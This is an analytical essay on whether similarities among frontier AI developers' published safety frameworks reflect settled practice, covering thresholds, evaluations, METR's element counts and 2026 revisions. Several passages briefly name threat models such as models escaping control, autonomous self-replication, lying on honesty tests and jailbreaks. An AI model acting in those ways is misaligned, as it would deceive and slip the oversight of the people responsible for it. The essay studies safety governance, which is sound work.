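# Similarity among frontier AI developers' safety frameworks as evidence of settled practice

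## Developers' safety frameworks and the question their similarity raises

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since September 2023, these companies and several others have published documents, generally called safety frameworks, on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models, such as help with making biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or AI systems that escape their developers' control. Each company has its own name for its framework. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

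In most of the frameworks, the developer describes dangerous abilities in advance, promises to guard its models against theft and misuse, names circumstances in which it will stop, and assigns someone to check that all this happens. The companies are rivals, and no law required the first frameworks. The frameworks' growing similarity, or convergence, might therefore be evidence that the industry has learned how to manage severe risks, but it might also have other causes.

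### How a framework works

A framework is at bottom a set of if-then rules. It starts from a threat model, a plausible path from what an AI model can do to severe harm in the world. The most common threat models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. (METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

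The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability, and the passages that METR reproduces from it define two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, while a Critical capability opens a route with no ready precedent. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide.

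The developer then tests how close the model is to the threshold. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, so several developers commit to drawing out a model's full capability before they rely on the score. They usually run these evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment.

If the model has reached the threshold, the developer must apply safeguards. Some are for weight security, which means preventing theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Other safeguards are deployment mitigations, which apply to a model in use, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering for misuse, or restricting who has access. The developer goes ahead if the safeguards are good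 enough. Otherwise, a halting condition applies, which is a stated circumstance in which the developer will stop deploying or developing the model. These decisions are also subject to governance review, which is internal or outside oversight. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, although the company's leadership can override the group.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives an early worked example of how the parts fit together. In it, a language model can guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory steps of making a bioweapon. Its developer would need to be confident that no user could get such help from the model and that no malicious actor could steal the weights. If it could not stop users from getting the help, it would have to refrain from deploying the model, even inside the company. If it could not prevent theft, it would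 have to secure the weights as well as it could and build no further models with such abilities until its security improved. The risk of theft calls for the stricter response because not deploying a model does not protect weights that already exist.

OpenAI went through much of this sequence in public in the summer of 2026. Its framework rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level of ability in its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than High. It tightened security around Astra, extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new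 controls. By 1 September the company had gathered more evidence, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards for release.

The episode shows both what a framework can do and where one was not enough. OpenAI acted on the threshold before it was sure that Astra had crossed it, which is how a cautious rule should work. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the first announcement, also reported a two-week pause in one kind of training, prompted partly by a separate security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. In it, the company wrote that it needed an approach extending beyond its current framework. It also estimated that the new monitoring requires roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. That is a real burden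 for a company competing with other developers, and it affects how much rivals will agree to promise.

### Publication since 2023

The first framework was version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, which the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates to 19 September 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, published its general proposal for such frameworks on 26 September, having already consulted several parties about it. METR asked for five things: limits (which observations would make it unsafe to continue), protections, evaluation, a planned response that might include a pause, and accountability to outsiders. It also allowed a developer to continue past its limits if rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and every other remedy had failed, provided the developer said openly that its own work was no longer safe.

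METR expected regulators to learn from these documents. Developers would adopt frameworks, outsiders would compare and criticise them, and the practices that survived would inform standards and law. METR warned that regulators should not simply copy those practices, since outsiders would probably want higher standards than companies set for themselves. In October, after readers objected that the proposal could be mistaken for an alternative to regulation, METR revised the text to say that it was not one.

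The UK government took up the idea in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published on 27 October, days before the first international AI Safety Summit. The document described "responsible capability scaling" as seven practices, including setting risk thresholds in advance and preparing to pause. The government offered the measures as options for companies to consider and cautioned that some might prove infeasible or undesirable. OpenAI (2023) published a test version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December.

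The largest push came from the summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a set of voluntary undertakings, which the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives in full. Each company was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. The companies undertook to:

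- assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how they chose them;
- say how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and what they would do if a model reached one;
- "in the extreme", not develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep the risk below the thresholds;
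- assign internal roles, responsibilities and resources for all this;
- report publicly on how they carried it out, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

The Seoul text sets out what a framework should cover but leaves most of the content open. A company may define its thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which the model is used. It must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in its assessments. Two companies could follow these terms and produce documents with matching headings but quite different rules.

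The list of signatories grew to twenty in February 2025, when Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined just before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated frameworks during 2025. METR's full list of companies with frameworks, from December 2025, also had twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. All twelve had signed at Seoul or joined later. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the other eight signatories had published no framework. Of the remaining two, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had written about AI that runs on its devices.

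Twelve is still the best figure for the whole field, though several of the documents have changed since. Anthropic's current version is 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026. OpenAI still uses the April 2025 second version of its Preparedness Framework but announced in August 2026 that it would revise it. In May OpenAI (2026) added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices correspond to legal requirements in California and the European Union. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a nonprofit and a panel of outside experts grade nine companies, credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks than before. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had none, and the index calls on France's Mistral to publish one. Mistral and Z.ai (as Zhipu) were among the original sixteen companies that promised at Seoul to publish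 frameworks, and more than a year after the Paris deadline they had still not done so.

### What would make the practice settled

A practice is settled when it is widely followed, specified in similar detail, stable over time and supported by evidence that it works. Similar documents alone do not establish any of these conditions.

A framework is good evidence of what a company was willing to announce. Checking whether the company did what it announced requires comparing the text with its tests, its model releases and their dates. OpenAI's announcements about Astra are better evidence of what a developer does in practice, although they come from the company itself and concern a single model. The comparison is often hard to make. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of the twelve published frameworks, found many commitments too vague for a reader to determine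 whether the company had kept them.

Comparing the frameworks' details is a stricter test of similarity than comparing their headings. Most of the frameworks cover biological weapons, but the thresholds in the passages METR collects differ in whom the model must help and by how much. The threshold from G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, refers to an individual with only introductory experience in biology. Google DeepMind's depends on the additional expected harm "at severe scale" from actors with low to medium resources, compared with a world without generative AI. A model could therefore cross G42's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, even if both companies assessed it correctly.

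As for stability, Anthropic has issued nine versions of its framework in less than three years. Frequent revision is not a fault in a young field, and Anthropic has always described the framework as a living document, but the February 2026 rewrite changed the substance. Anthropic had previously committed to bringing the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates the plans it expects to carry out regardless of other companies from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. If several developers weaken the same commitment at about the same time, their frameworks can stay similar even though the practice is still changing.

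Evidence that a practice works is the hardest of the four to obtain. An adequate practice reduces the risk it addresses to a level that its users can defend with evidence. For an ordinary hazard, one might compare the number of accidents before and after the practice was adopted. The worst harms in these frameworks have not happened, so a year without them is little evidence that the safeguards prevented them. In 2023 METR called the science of testing for catastrophic risks very new and saw no assurance that tests would catch the early warning signs without constant false alarms. The December 2025 study scored each framework and estimated the score of a company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers. That company would score 54%, three times the median at the time, so by the study's criteria even the developers' best written practices combined would leave a good deal undone.

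### Why the cause of the similarity matters

Three main explanations could account for the convergence. Developers may have settled on the same practices because experience and testing proved them sound. They may have copied one another and listened to the same advisers, so that twelve frameworks reflect little more independent judgement than the first two or three did. Or the shared text may contain only the commitments that every developer would accept, leaving out more demanding ones that at least one company would refuse. Different explanations can also apply to different parts of the same document. For example, companies might protect their weights because theft plainly hurts them, but describe their thresholds in a certain way because an earlier framework did.

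Which explanation is correct matters in practice, because courts and legislatures look to common practice when deciding what to require of companies. A judge who asks whether a developer took reasonable care will want to know what other developers do, and a legislator drafting a safety rule will look for measures that companies already carry out. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk. If the frameworks are similar because the shared practices proved sound, a developer that ignores those practices needs to justify doing so, and a law that requires them is based on experience. If developers copied one another, the number that adopted a practice is little evidence that it works, and an error in the early frameworks may have spread to the rest. If the shared text is the least that all the developers would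 accept, a court that treats it as reasonable care lets the companies set their own standard.

Law also makes the evidence harder to interpret. Once a statute requires a framework to have certain parts, companies will include those parts whatever they think of them, as OpenAI's second document of May 2026 already illustrates. The frameworks that developers wrote before such requirements applied are therefore better evidence of what they agreed on by choice, though companies wrote many of these to keep a promise made in Seoul.

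## What the published frameworks have in common

METR's *Common Elements* report of December 2025 is the usual source for what the twelve frameworks share. Three of its nine elements appear in all twelve frameworks, and every element appears in more than half. Later work still uses these counts, including *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). That paper calls earlier comparisons of this kind structural, meaning that they record which parts a framework has but not whether, for example, two companies' thresholds mean the same thing.

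### How METR counted

METR defines each element in a sentence or two and then quotes, for each company, any passage it considers to meet the definition. A framework with such a passage counts as having the element, whether the passage is a page of detailed requirements or a single sentence of intent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published the same month, rated the quality of the commitments, which METR did not do.

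METR signs the report as an organisation and does not name the people who did the coding or say whether a second reader checked their decisions. It warns that it may have overlooked an element and that a company may keep some of its rules in other documents. METR prints the passages it relied on, so anyone can check a mark against the text.

The table shows the number of frameworks, out of twelve, in which METR found each element. It also shows the counts from the previous edition (March 2025), which covered the same companies.

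| Element | What it means | March 2025 | December 2025 | Missing in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment mitigations | The company limits access to a model, or what the model will do, so that users cannot exploit its dangerous abilities. | 11 | 12 | None |
| Accountability | The company sets up governance review or public reporting to check that it carries out the framework. | 10 | 12 | None |
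| Update policy | The company intends to revise the framework from time to time. | 12 | 12 | None |
| Weight security | The company protects the model's weights from theft. | 11 | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | The company describes levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. | 9 | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | The company will not deploy a model while it lacks adequate safeguards. | 8 | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
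| Evaluation frequency | The company states when, or how often, it will test its models. | 9 | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | The company will stop developing a model while it lacks adequate safeguards. | 7 | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full capability elicitation | The company designs its tests to bring out everything that a model can do. | 7 | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

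Six of the twelve frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, have all nine elements. Amazon's lacks only a condition for halting development. The other five account for 18 of the 19 gaps.

Some of those five companies are in a different position from the leading developers. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, wrote its framework around risks to its customers. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, had not yet reached the frontier and promised to run a full set of dangerous-capability tests once a model scored above 50% on a particular coding benchmark. The companies with the most capable models therefore agree more closely than the totals suggest. The exception is xAI, which competes at the frontier but whose framework has six of the nine elements.

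### From three frameworks to twelve

The first edition, which METR published in August 2024, compared only the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It listed only what the three had in common, so all eight elements necessarily appeared in every framework it compared. For the March 2025 edition, METR split the halting condition into one for deployment and one for development, and looked for the resulting nine elements in nine newer frameworks, most of them very recent. The number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

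In March, the update policy was the only element still found in every framework. By December, every framework also included deployment mitigations and accountability, and all but one company's included weight security. Capability thresholds, evaluation frequency and conditions for halting deployment were each missing from three frameworks, conditions for halting development from four, and full capability elicitation from five.

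METR drew the elements on its list from the first three frameworks, so the counts measure how closely later frameworks resemble those three. If the nine newcomers shared a practice that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lacked, METR's table would have no row for it. METR had also proposed frameworks of this kind in 2023, and several of the elements correspond to what it asked for then. None of this makes the counts wrong, but they are better suited to showing resemblance to an early model than to finding out what the industry as a whole does.

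The rise in the total number of marks, from 84 in March to 89 in December, is weak evidence that the frameworks are converging. Some of the rise may reflect real change, since xAI had replaced a draft with a finished document in the meantime. But Cohere's new mark for deployment mitigations seems to come from a second reading of the same text, because the passages that METR quotes in December still describe Cohere's document as the first published version. Evaluation frequency stayed at nine only because Meta gained a mark and xAI lost one. With twelve documents and no published coding rules, a change of one or two marks is too small to count as a trend.

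### What it takes to earn a mark

The three unanimous elements are also the ones developers can satisfy in the most ways. Under deployment mitigations, METR quotes seven criteria from version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework. One requires Anthropic to show through adversarial testing that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help from the system consistently. METR also credits Nvidia with this element for a plan to stop customers from freely retraining its frontier models in one of its software tools without safeguards, and Cohere for blocklists, filters and human review of unsafe outputs in general.

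Commitments on accountability cover a similar range. Anthropic committed to an outside review of its procedures about once a year and to anonymous reporting of breaches. Cohere's chief executive delegates to the chief scientist the final decision on whether a product is ready. xAI designates "risk owners" and lists steps it may take in an emergency. On updates, Microsoft promises to discuss possible improvements every six months, while Naver, a South Korean internet company, promises only to keep its framework up to date. Any serious developer would probably pass these three tests, since any company that releases a model has some safeguards on it and someone who approves the release, and can say that it will revise a document.

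The rarer elements are more specific, such as a level of ability at which the rules change or a circumstance in which work stops. The rarest is full capability elicitation, which requires a developer to try to draw out its own model's dangerous abilities as fully as possible. Anthropic's version 2.2 called for tests on models without the safety training that might hide an ability, and with at least basic extra training to reduce refusals. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Elicitation takes time and expertise, and it can only make a model appear closer to a threshold, so a company reluctant to be bound would be expected to leave it out.

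The pattern has exceptions. Companies can also satisfy weight security in many ways, and yet Naver's framework lacks it. Nvidia's mark for weight security rests on a promise to restrict the weights to essential staff at first and to have rigorous security protocols, without saying what those are. And some of the marks for the rarer elements are thin as well:

- Nvidia's mark for halting development rests on part of a sentence, about "mechanisms to pause development when necessary".
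- xAI's mark for halting deployment rests on two numerical limits. To be deployed, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and it must lie in fewer than half of the cases in an honesty test.
- OpenAI's mark for halting deployment rests on the power of its Safety Advisory Group to find the safeguards insufficient, a finding that the company's leadership can override.

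G42's rule is much firmer. G42 must restrict a model's deployment if it cannot reach the required level of deployment mitigation, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the required level of security. Counting only halting conditions this firm would give totals well below nine and eight.

### Which risks the frameworks cover

The three main threat models (biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research) are not equally common. By METR's list, eleven of the twelve frameworks, all but Cohere's, cover biological or chemical weapons in some form. Ten cover cyberattack, and Cohere's mentions malware. Anthropic's is among the ten, although version 2.2 of its framework only kept cyber operations under investigation and set no threshold for them. Automated AI research, which could make capabilities grow faster than anyone can supervise them, appears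 in six: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta treats it as a possible way to strengthen a model's other abilities and accounts for it when testing those.

Other risks appear in only a few frameworks. Google DeepMind, xAI and Naver cover loss of human control over a model, or misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind and Nvidia cover large-scale manipulation or persuasion. Nvidia and Cohere include unlawful discrimination, and Cohere also includes child sexual exploitation.

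Some of this agreement disappeared because the original three developers revised their frameworks, not because more developers published their own. In August 2024, METR found four threat models in all three frameworks. The fourth was autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other servers and earns the money to keep running. By December 2025, none of the three listed it as a separate threat model. OpenAI had moved it to a group of topics that need more research, and only Magic still had a separate threshold for it. During 2025, OpenAI also dropped persuasion from its tracked risks, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation. The list of covered risks outside weapons and cyberattack was therefore still unsettled at the end of 2025.

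The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* includes its own table of the twelve frameworks, which sets out the risks that each covers and the tiers into which it sorts them. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the frameworks cover similar risks, with slight variations, and use different tiers and approaches to managing them. Their table differs from METR's in an instructive way. It lists "risk tiers or equivalent" for all twelve companies, including the three that METR marks as having no capability thresholds:

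- Nvidia gives a model a risk score from one to five, and the score determines who must document or approve the work. At the highest score, approval falls to an independent committee.
- Cohere ranks the likelihood and severity of harm in the setting where a customer uses the model.
- Naver sorts systems into low risk, risk identified and high risk, and does not deploy the last group.

These tiers rank the risk of a model or of a use, whereas METR looks for a described level of dangerous ability. Both readings are defensible, so one can count either nine or all twelve frameworks as having thresholds. The two sources also differ on G42. Bengio and colleagues list autonomous operation and advanced manipulation among the risks its framework covers, while METR lists only biological threats and cyberattacks.

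Bengio and colleagues also identify a common procedure that METR does not list as a separate element. The frameworks commonly require developers to assess a model's capabilities before applying safeguards, and then to either analyze the remaining risk or make a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough. The frameworks also give less emphasis to risks such as unlawful surveillance and non-consensual sexual imagery, although these harms are prominent.

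### How the frameworks compare with international standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) looks for shared omissions more systematically, by comparing five frameworks with international risk management standards. It uses Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta as examples because their frameworks were among the most established. All five frameworks have every element on METR's list, so the comparison covers the group whose documents are most alike.

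The main standards were ISO 31000, which applies to organisations of any kind, and ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts it to AI. The authors also drew on others, including the standard for medical devices. They described what the frameworks and the standards have at each stage of risk management, from identifying a risk to treating it, but did not count anything.

The five frameworks share a general sequence of thresholds, tests and safeguards, and each has some arrangement for governance and transparency. Some of the wording is also similar. OpenAI's framework includes a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Meta's list is the same except that it has "catastrophic" instead of "severe" and omits "measurable". Few people would arrive at "instantaneous or irremediable" independently, so the two lists probably have a common source.

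The frameworks also tend to leave out the same things. The standards require an organisation to have a procedure for finding its risks, including new ones. The developers mostly begin with a fixed list, although Meta describes workshops with outside experts for identifying more. The developers rarely define risk, which the medical-device standard defines as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. They also do not usually explain why they set a threshold where they did. Anthropic goes furthest, stating that it modelled its levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms.

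Most important, the developers do not show how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. In aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. Most of the developers' thresholds instead describe in words a scenario to avoid, so it is unclear whether a company's thresholds for biological weapons and for automated research represent the same level of risk.

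The frameworks also have features that the general standards lack. Anthropic and Microsoft run a quick assessment first and a deeper one only if the first shows a need for it. Microsoft has channels for reporting serious incidents, and OpenAI provides for outside experts to stress-test its safeguards in some cases. Ziosi and colleagues regard these features as contributions and recommend combining them with the rigour of the standards.

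Experts could reasonably disagree about how damaging the omissions are. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the missing reasoning may exist inside the companies. Several of them work for standards organisations, and they wanted to improve future standards, so they may have given more weight to formal procedure than a developer would. It is also much easier to estimate how often an aircraft part fails than how often a new kind of model will help someone start an epidemic. Still, safety engineers in older industries regard these steps as basic, and five leading developers mostly leave them implicit. The developers' agreement covers how to respond to a dangerous model much better than it covers why that response should be enough.

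### Where revisions in 2026 have overtaken the counts

By late November 2026 METR had published no newer count, and two of the three original developers had since changed their documents or announced that they would. The counts for halting conditions are the most out of date. METR coded version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, under which Anthropic would pause training, withdraw a model or delete its weights if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 on 24 February. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any of its existing safeguards. If METR removed Anthropic's two marks, the totals would fall to eight for halting deployment and seven for halting development. A lenient coder might still find some halting condition in the new text,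 since other companies needed little to earn the mark.

OpenAI's threshold for halting development may not last either. Under its framework, OpenAI must stop developing any model that reaches a Critical capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards for that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework because its models are approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. If the new version specifies those safeguards, the requirement to stop will no longer apply, and a different rule will presumably replace it.

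In other respects the frameworks have grown since METR's count. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body at Anthropic, has had the power to request outside reviews of these reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. This change would not appear in METR's table, because Anthropic was already marked for accountability.

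The list of covered risks has also grown. OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has tiers for cyberattack, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, specifies the same four risks. The Preparedness Framework that METR coded does not include manipulation or loss of control among its tracked risks.

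A newer similarity is that some frameworks make the strictest security measures depend on what other developers do. RAND, a US research institute, has defined five security levels, the fourth of which should stop most standard operations by the world's leading hacking organisations. In version 3.0 of its framework, from 2025, Google DeepMind recommended this level for models that can fully automate the work of its own research teams, but added that the whole field would have to adopt it. Anthropic's version 3.0 likewise turned the fourth level into a recommendation for the industry. If other developers follow, their frameworks will become more alike in this respect.

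## The view that developers agree because the practices proved sound

Some leading experts on safety frameworks regard the resemblance as a sign that developers are learning. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that frameworks "have become standard practice amongst frontier AI developers". Their post appeared on the blog of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, reports "a preliminary consensus among member firms" on how to structure a framework and describes capability thresholds as "current best practice".

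Neither body claims to have shown that frameworks prevent catastrophes. The case for this view is that companies with quite different businesses adopted the same structure and kept most of it once they had to use it, and that experts outside the companies approve of it.

### Different businesses, similar frameworks

Frontier developers make money in different ways, so the same promise restricts some more than others. Meta has released the weights of many of its models for anyone to download, and it cannot take them back once people have copied them. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models whose weights they keep. Microsoft and Amazon also rent out computing power, and Nvidia sells chips. Despite these differences, the six frameworks in which METR found all nine common elements include those of Meta, Microsoft and G42 as well as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If each company had written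 only what suited its own products, the frameworks would probably differ more.

This is fair evidence that the structure suits more than one kind of company, but it has limits. Nvidia, the only chip maker in the group, has no capability thresholds. METR also notes that Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular domains, and that xAI and Magic rely on numerical benchmarks much more than most of the others. Being in different businesses also does not make companies' judgements independent, since every company can read its rivals' frameworks before writing its own.

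### What survived use

A rule that a company has applied to a real model deserves more confidence than one it has only written down. By late 2025 developers had applied the central rule, that models with stronger abilities need stronger safeguards. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) reports that recent models, including Anthropic's Claude 4, had crossed thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which triggered stronger security and deployment mitigations under the developers' frameworks. OpenAI followed the same rule for cyberattacks in its response to Astra in 2026.

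Most developers kept the threshold structure after this experience and extended it, although they could have abandoned it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers revised their frameworks in 2025 to add sections on harmful manipulation, misalignment and autonomous replication. Even Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite left the company's existing safeguards in place.

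The halting condition has held up less well. When only a handful of companies had frameworks, the Forum wrote in its brief on components that every existing framework committed the developer to act, for example by restricting development and deployment, if it lacked effective safeguards. By December 2025, METR could find no condition for halting development in four of the twelve frameworks, and Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause. Anthropic's change does not show that pausing fails to reduce the risk from the model in question. The company may have learned from experience here too, but about competition, since a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals carry on.

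### The UK paper and other outside endorsements

*Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) is the best-known outside account of good practice. Published on 5 February 2025, shortly before the Paris summit at which the Seoul commitments fell due, it summarises what companies, governments and researchers then thought about how to write an effective framework. It includes practices that appear promising and are gaining recognition among experts, and groups them into risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance.

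The Forum's brief covers much the same ground and gives an idea of what such practices look like:

- To identify risks, a developer consults specialists in each field and works out specific threat models.
- It explains why it chose its thresholds, and says when it will test its models. It might test after every two-, four- or sixfold increase in relevant capabilities, for example.
- It describes the safeguards that apply at each threshold and keeps checking that they are adequate.
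- For governance, it sets up internal and external oversight and a procedure for changing the framework, including any events that would trigger a revision.

In 2023 the UK government offered companies a set of "promising ideas and emerging processes". By February 2025 several companies had published frameworks, so the UK authors had more to draw on than the government had. But they call frameworks novel and rapidly developing, and offer their paper partly as a starting point for further discussion.

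Government experts have since agreed on some practices. In July 2026 an international network of public AI institutes, from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first guidance on best practice, written for outside evaluators. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full capability and keep records of the tests.

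The guidance supports only the testing part of a framework and does not address what a developer should do with the results. If developers adopted practices because experts found them sound, elicitation should be among the most common elements, but it is the rarest on METR's list. Perhaps expert advice takes time to reach the frameworks, or perhaps how demanding a practice is matters as much as how sound it is.

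### How the Frontier Model Forum records its members' experience

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its *Safety Frameworks Workstream* aims to refine the idea of a framework, establish best practices and help companies apply them. Most of the information it draws on comes from the members. The Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* is based on interviews and workshops that staff held with the members' safety experts. It gives general advice, such as recommending that evaluators vary the wording of their questions because a small change in a prompt can greatly change a model's score.

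A series of longer technical reports followed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the series as "incorporating lessons from early adopters". The report on testing, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, shows best what those lessons are. It refers mainly to the practices of Forum members and describes three kinds of assessment:

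- **Relative capability assessment.** The developer compares a new model with one that it has already assessed. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks than a model that was safe enough to release, the developer may need no further tests. Most of the work is automated and takes days.
- **Bottleneck assessment.** The developer tests for a skill that an attacker would need and probably lacks. If laboratory skill is what stops novices from making a biological weapon, the question is whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory procedures. This can take from a few days to a couple of weeks.
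- **Threat simulation assessment.** The developer has people act out a large part of an attack, using safe substitutes for the dangerous steps. Some biology novices attempt the tasks with the model's help and others with ordinary online resources, and the difference in their success measures what the model adds. These studies are so expensive that the Forum suggests running them periodically, to judge the risk from the field as a whole, instead of for every new model.

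A developer can move from one kind to the next as a model becomes more capable, but in practice it may use several at once.

Much of the detailed advice reads as if it came from people who had run these tests and had trouble with them. The Forum recommends keeping versions of a model that refuse fewer requests, for testing only. Some developers have tried assessing an unfinished model and then checking automatically that later training changed little, but the technique is not yet reliable. Others write down their methods in advance so they cannot adjust the criteria to suit the results. The Forum sees the value of this but warns that it may sometimes be undesirable, because evaluators often discover an experiment's flaws only while running it. It also suggests giving results an expiry date, since users may find better ways to draw out a model's abilities months after its release.

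The Forum based the report partly on its members' own experience and partly on publications by the UK and US government institutes, Google, RAND, METR and a California policy group. The report's agreement with those publications is therefore not separate confirmation of them.

The report is a credible and useful record of what leading developers do, but it is much weaker evidence that the assessments work. It gives no figures for how often the assessments detected a dangerous ability, missed one or raised a false alarm. The Forum acknowledges that evaluators have no agreed method for turning the results of a simulation into an estimate of real-world risk. The report also gives no detailed guidance on when a capability becomes concerning enough to require more safeguards, the judgement on which every capability threshold depends. A relative assessment also repeats any mistake the developer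 made about the earlier model.

### Graded controls in older fields

The idea of matching safeguards to the level of danger is older than the developers' frameworks. American laboratories use four biosafety levels. At the first, researchers handle microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, and can work at an open bench. At the fourth, for viruses such as Ebola, they wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through sealed cabinets. Anthropic's levels loosely follow these. Makers of aircraft software likewise check it more thoroughly when a failure would have worse consequences. On this view, the frameworks apply a principle that other fields have used for decades, so developers did not have to prove it from scratch.

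Researchers have looked to older fields for more than thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes a review by Koessler and Schuett of risk assessment techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. The Forum borrowed from cybersecurity in November 2026, when it proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the scale resembles CVSS, the scoring system security teams use for software flaws. It grades a jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy.

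The argument works best for weight security, because weights are computer files that a thief can steal by many of the same means as other valuable data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* draws most of its advice from existing cybersecurity, such as encrypting the weights, giving each employee only the access the job requires, and requiring two or more administrators to act together on critical operations. These methods have a track record against the same kind of threat, even if frontier developers face unusually capable thieves.

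Developers based the form of their capability thresholds on the older controls, but they lack the kind of knowledge that supported those controls. Biologists can study the infections that an organism causes before deciding how to contain it. A developer usually has to describe a dangerous ability before any model has it, and then decide from indirect tests whether a new model does. A better prompt can also make a model more dangerous, a problem that biologists do not face.

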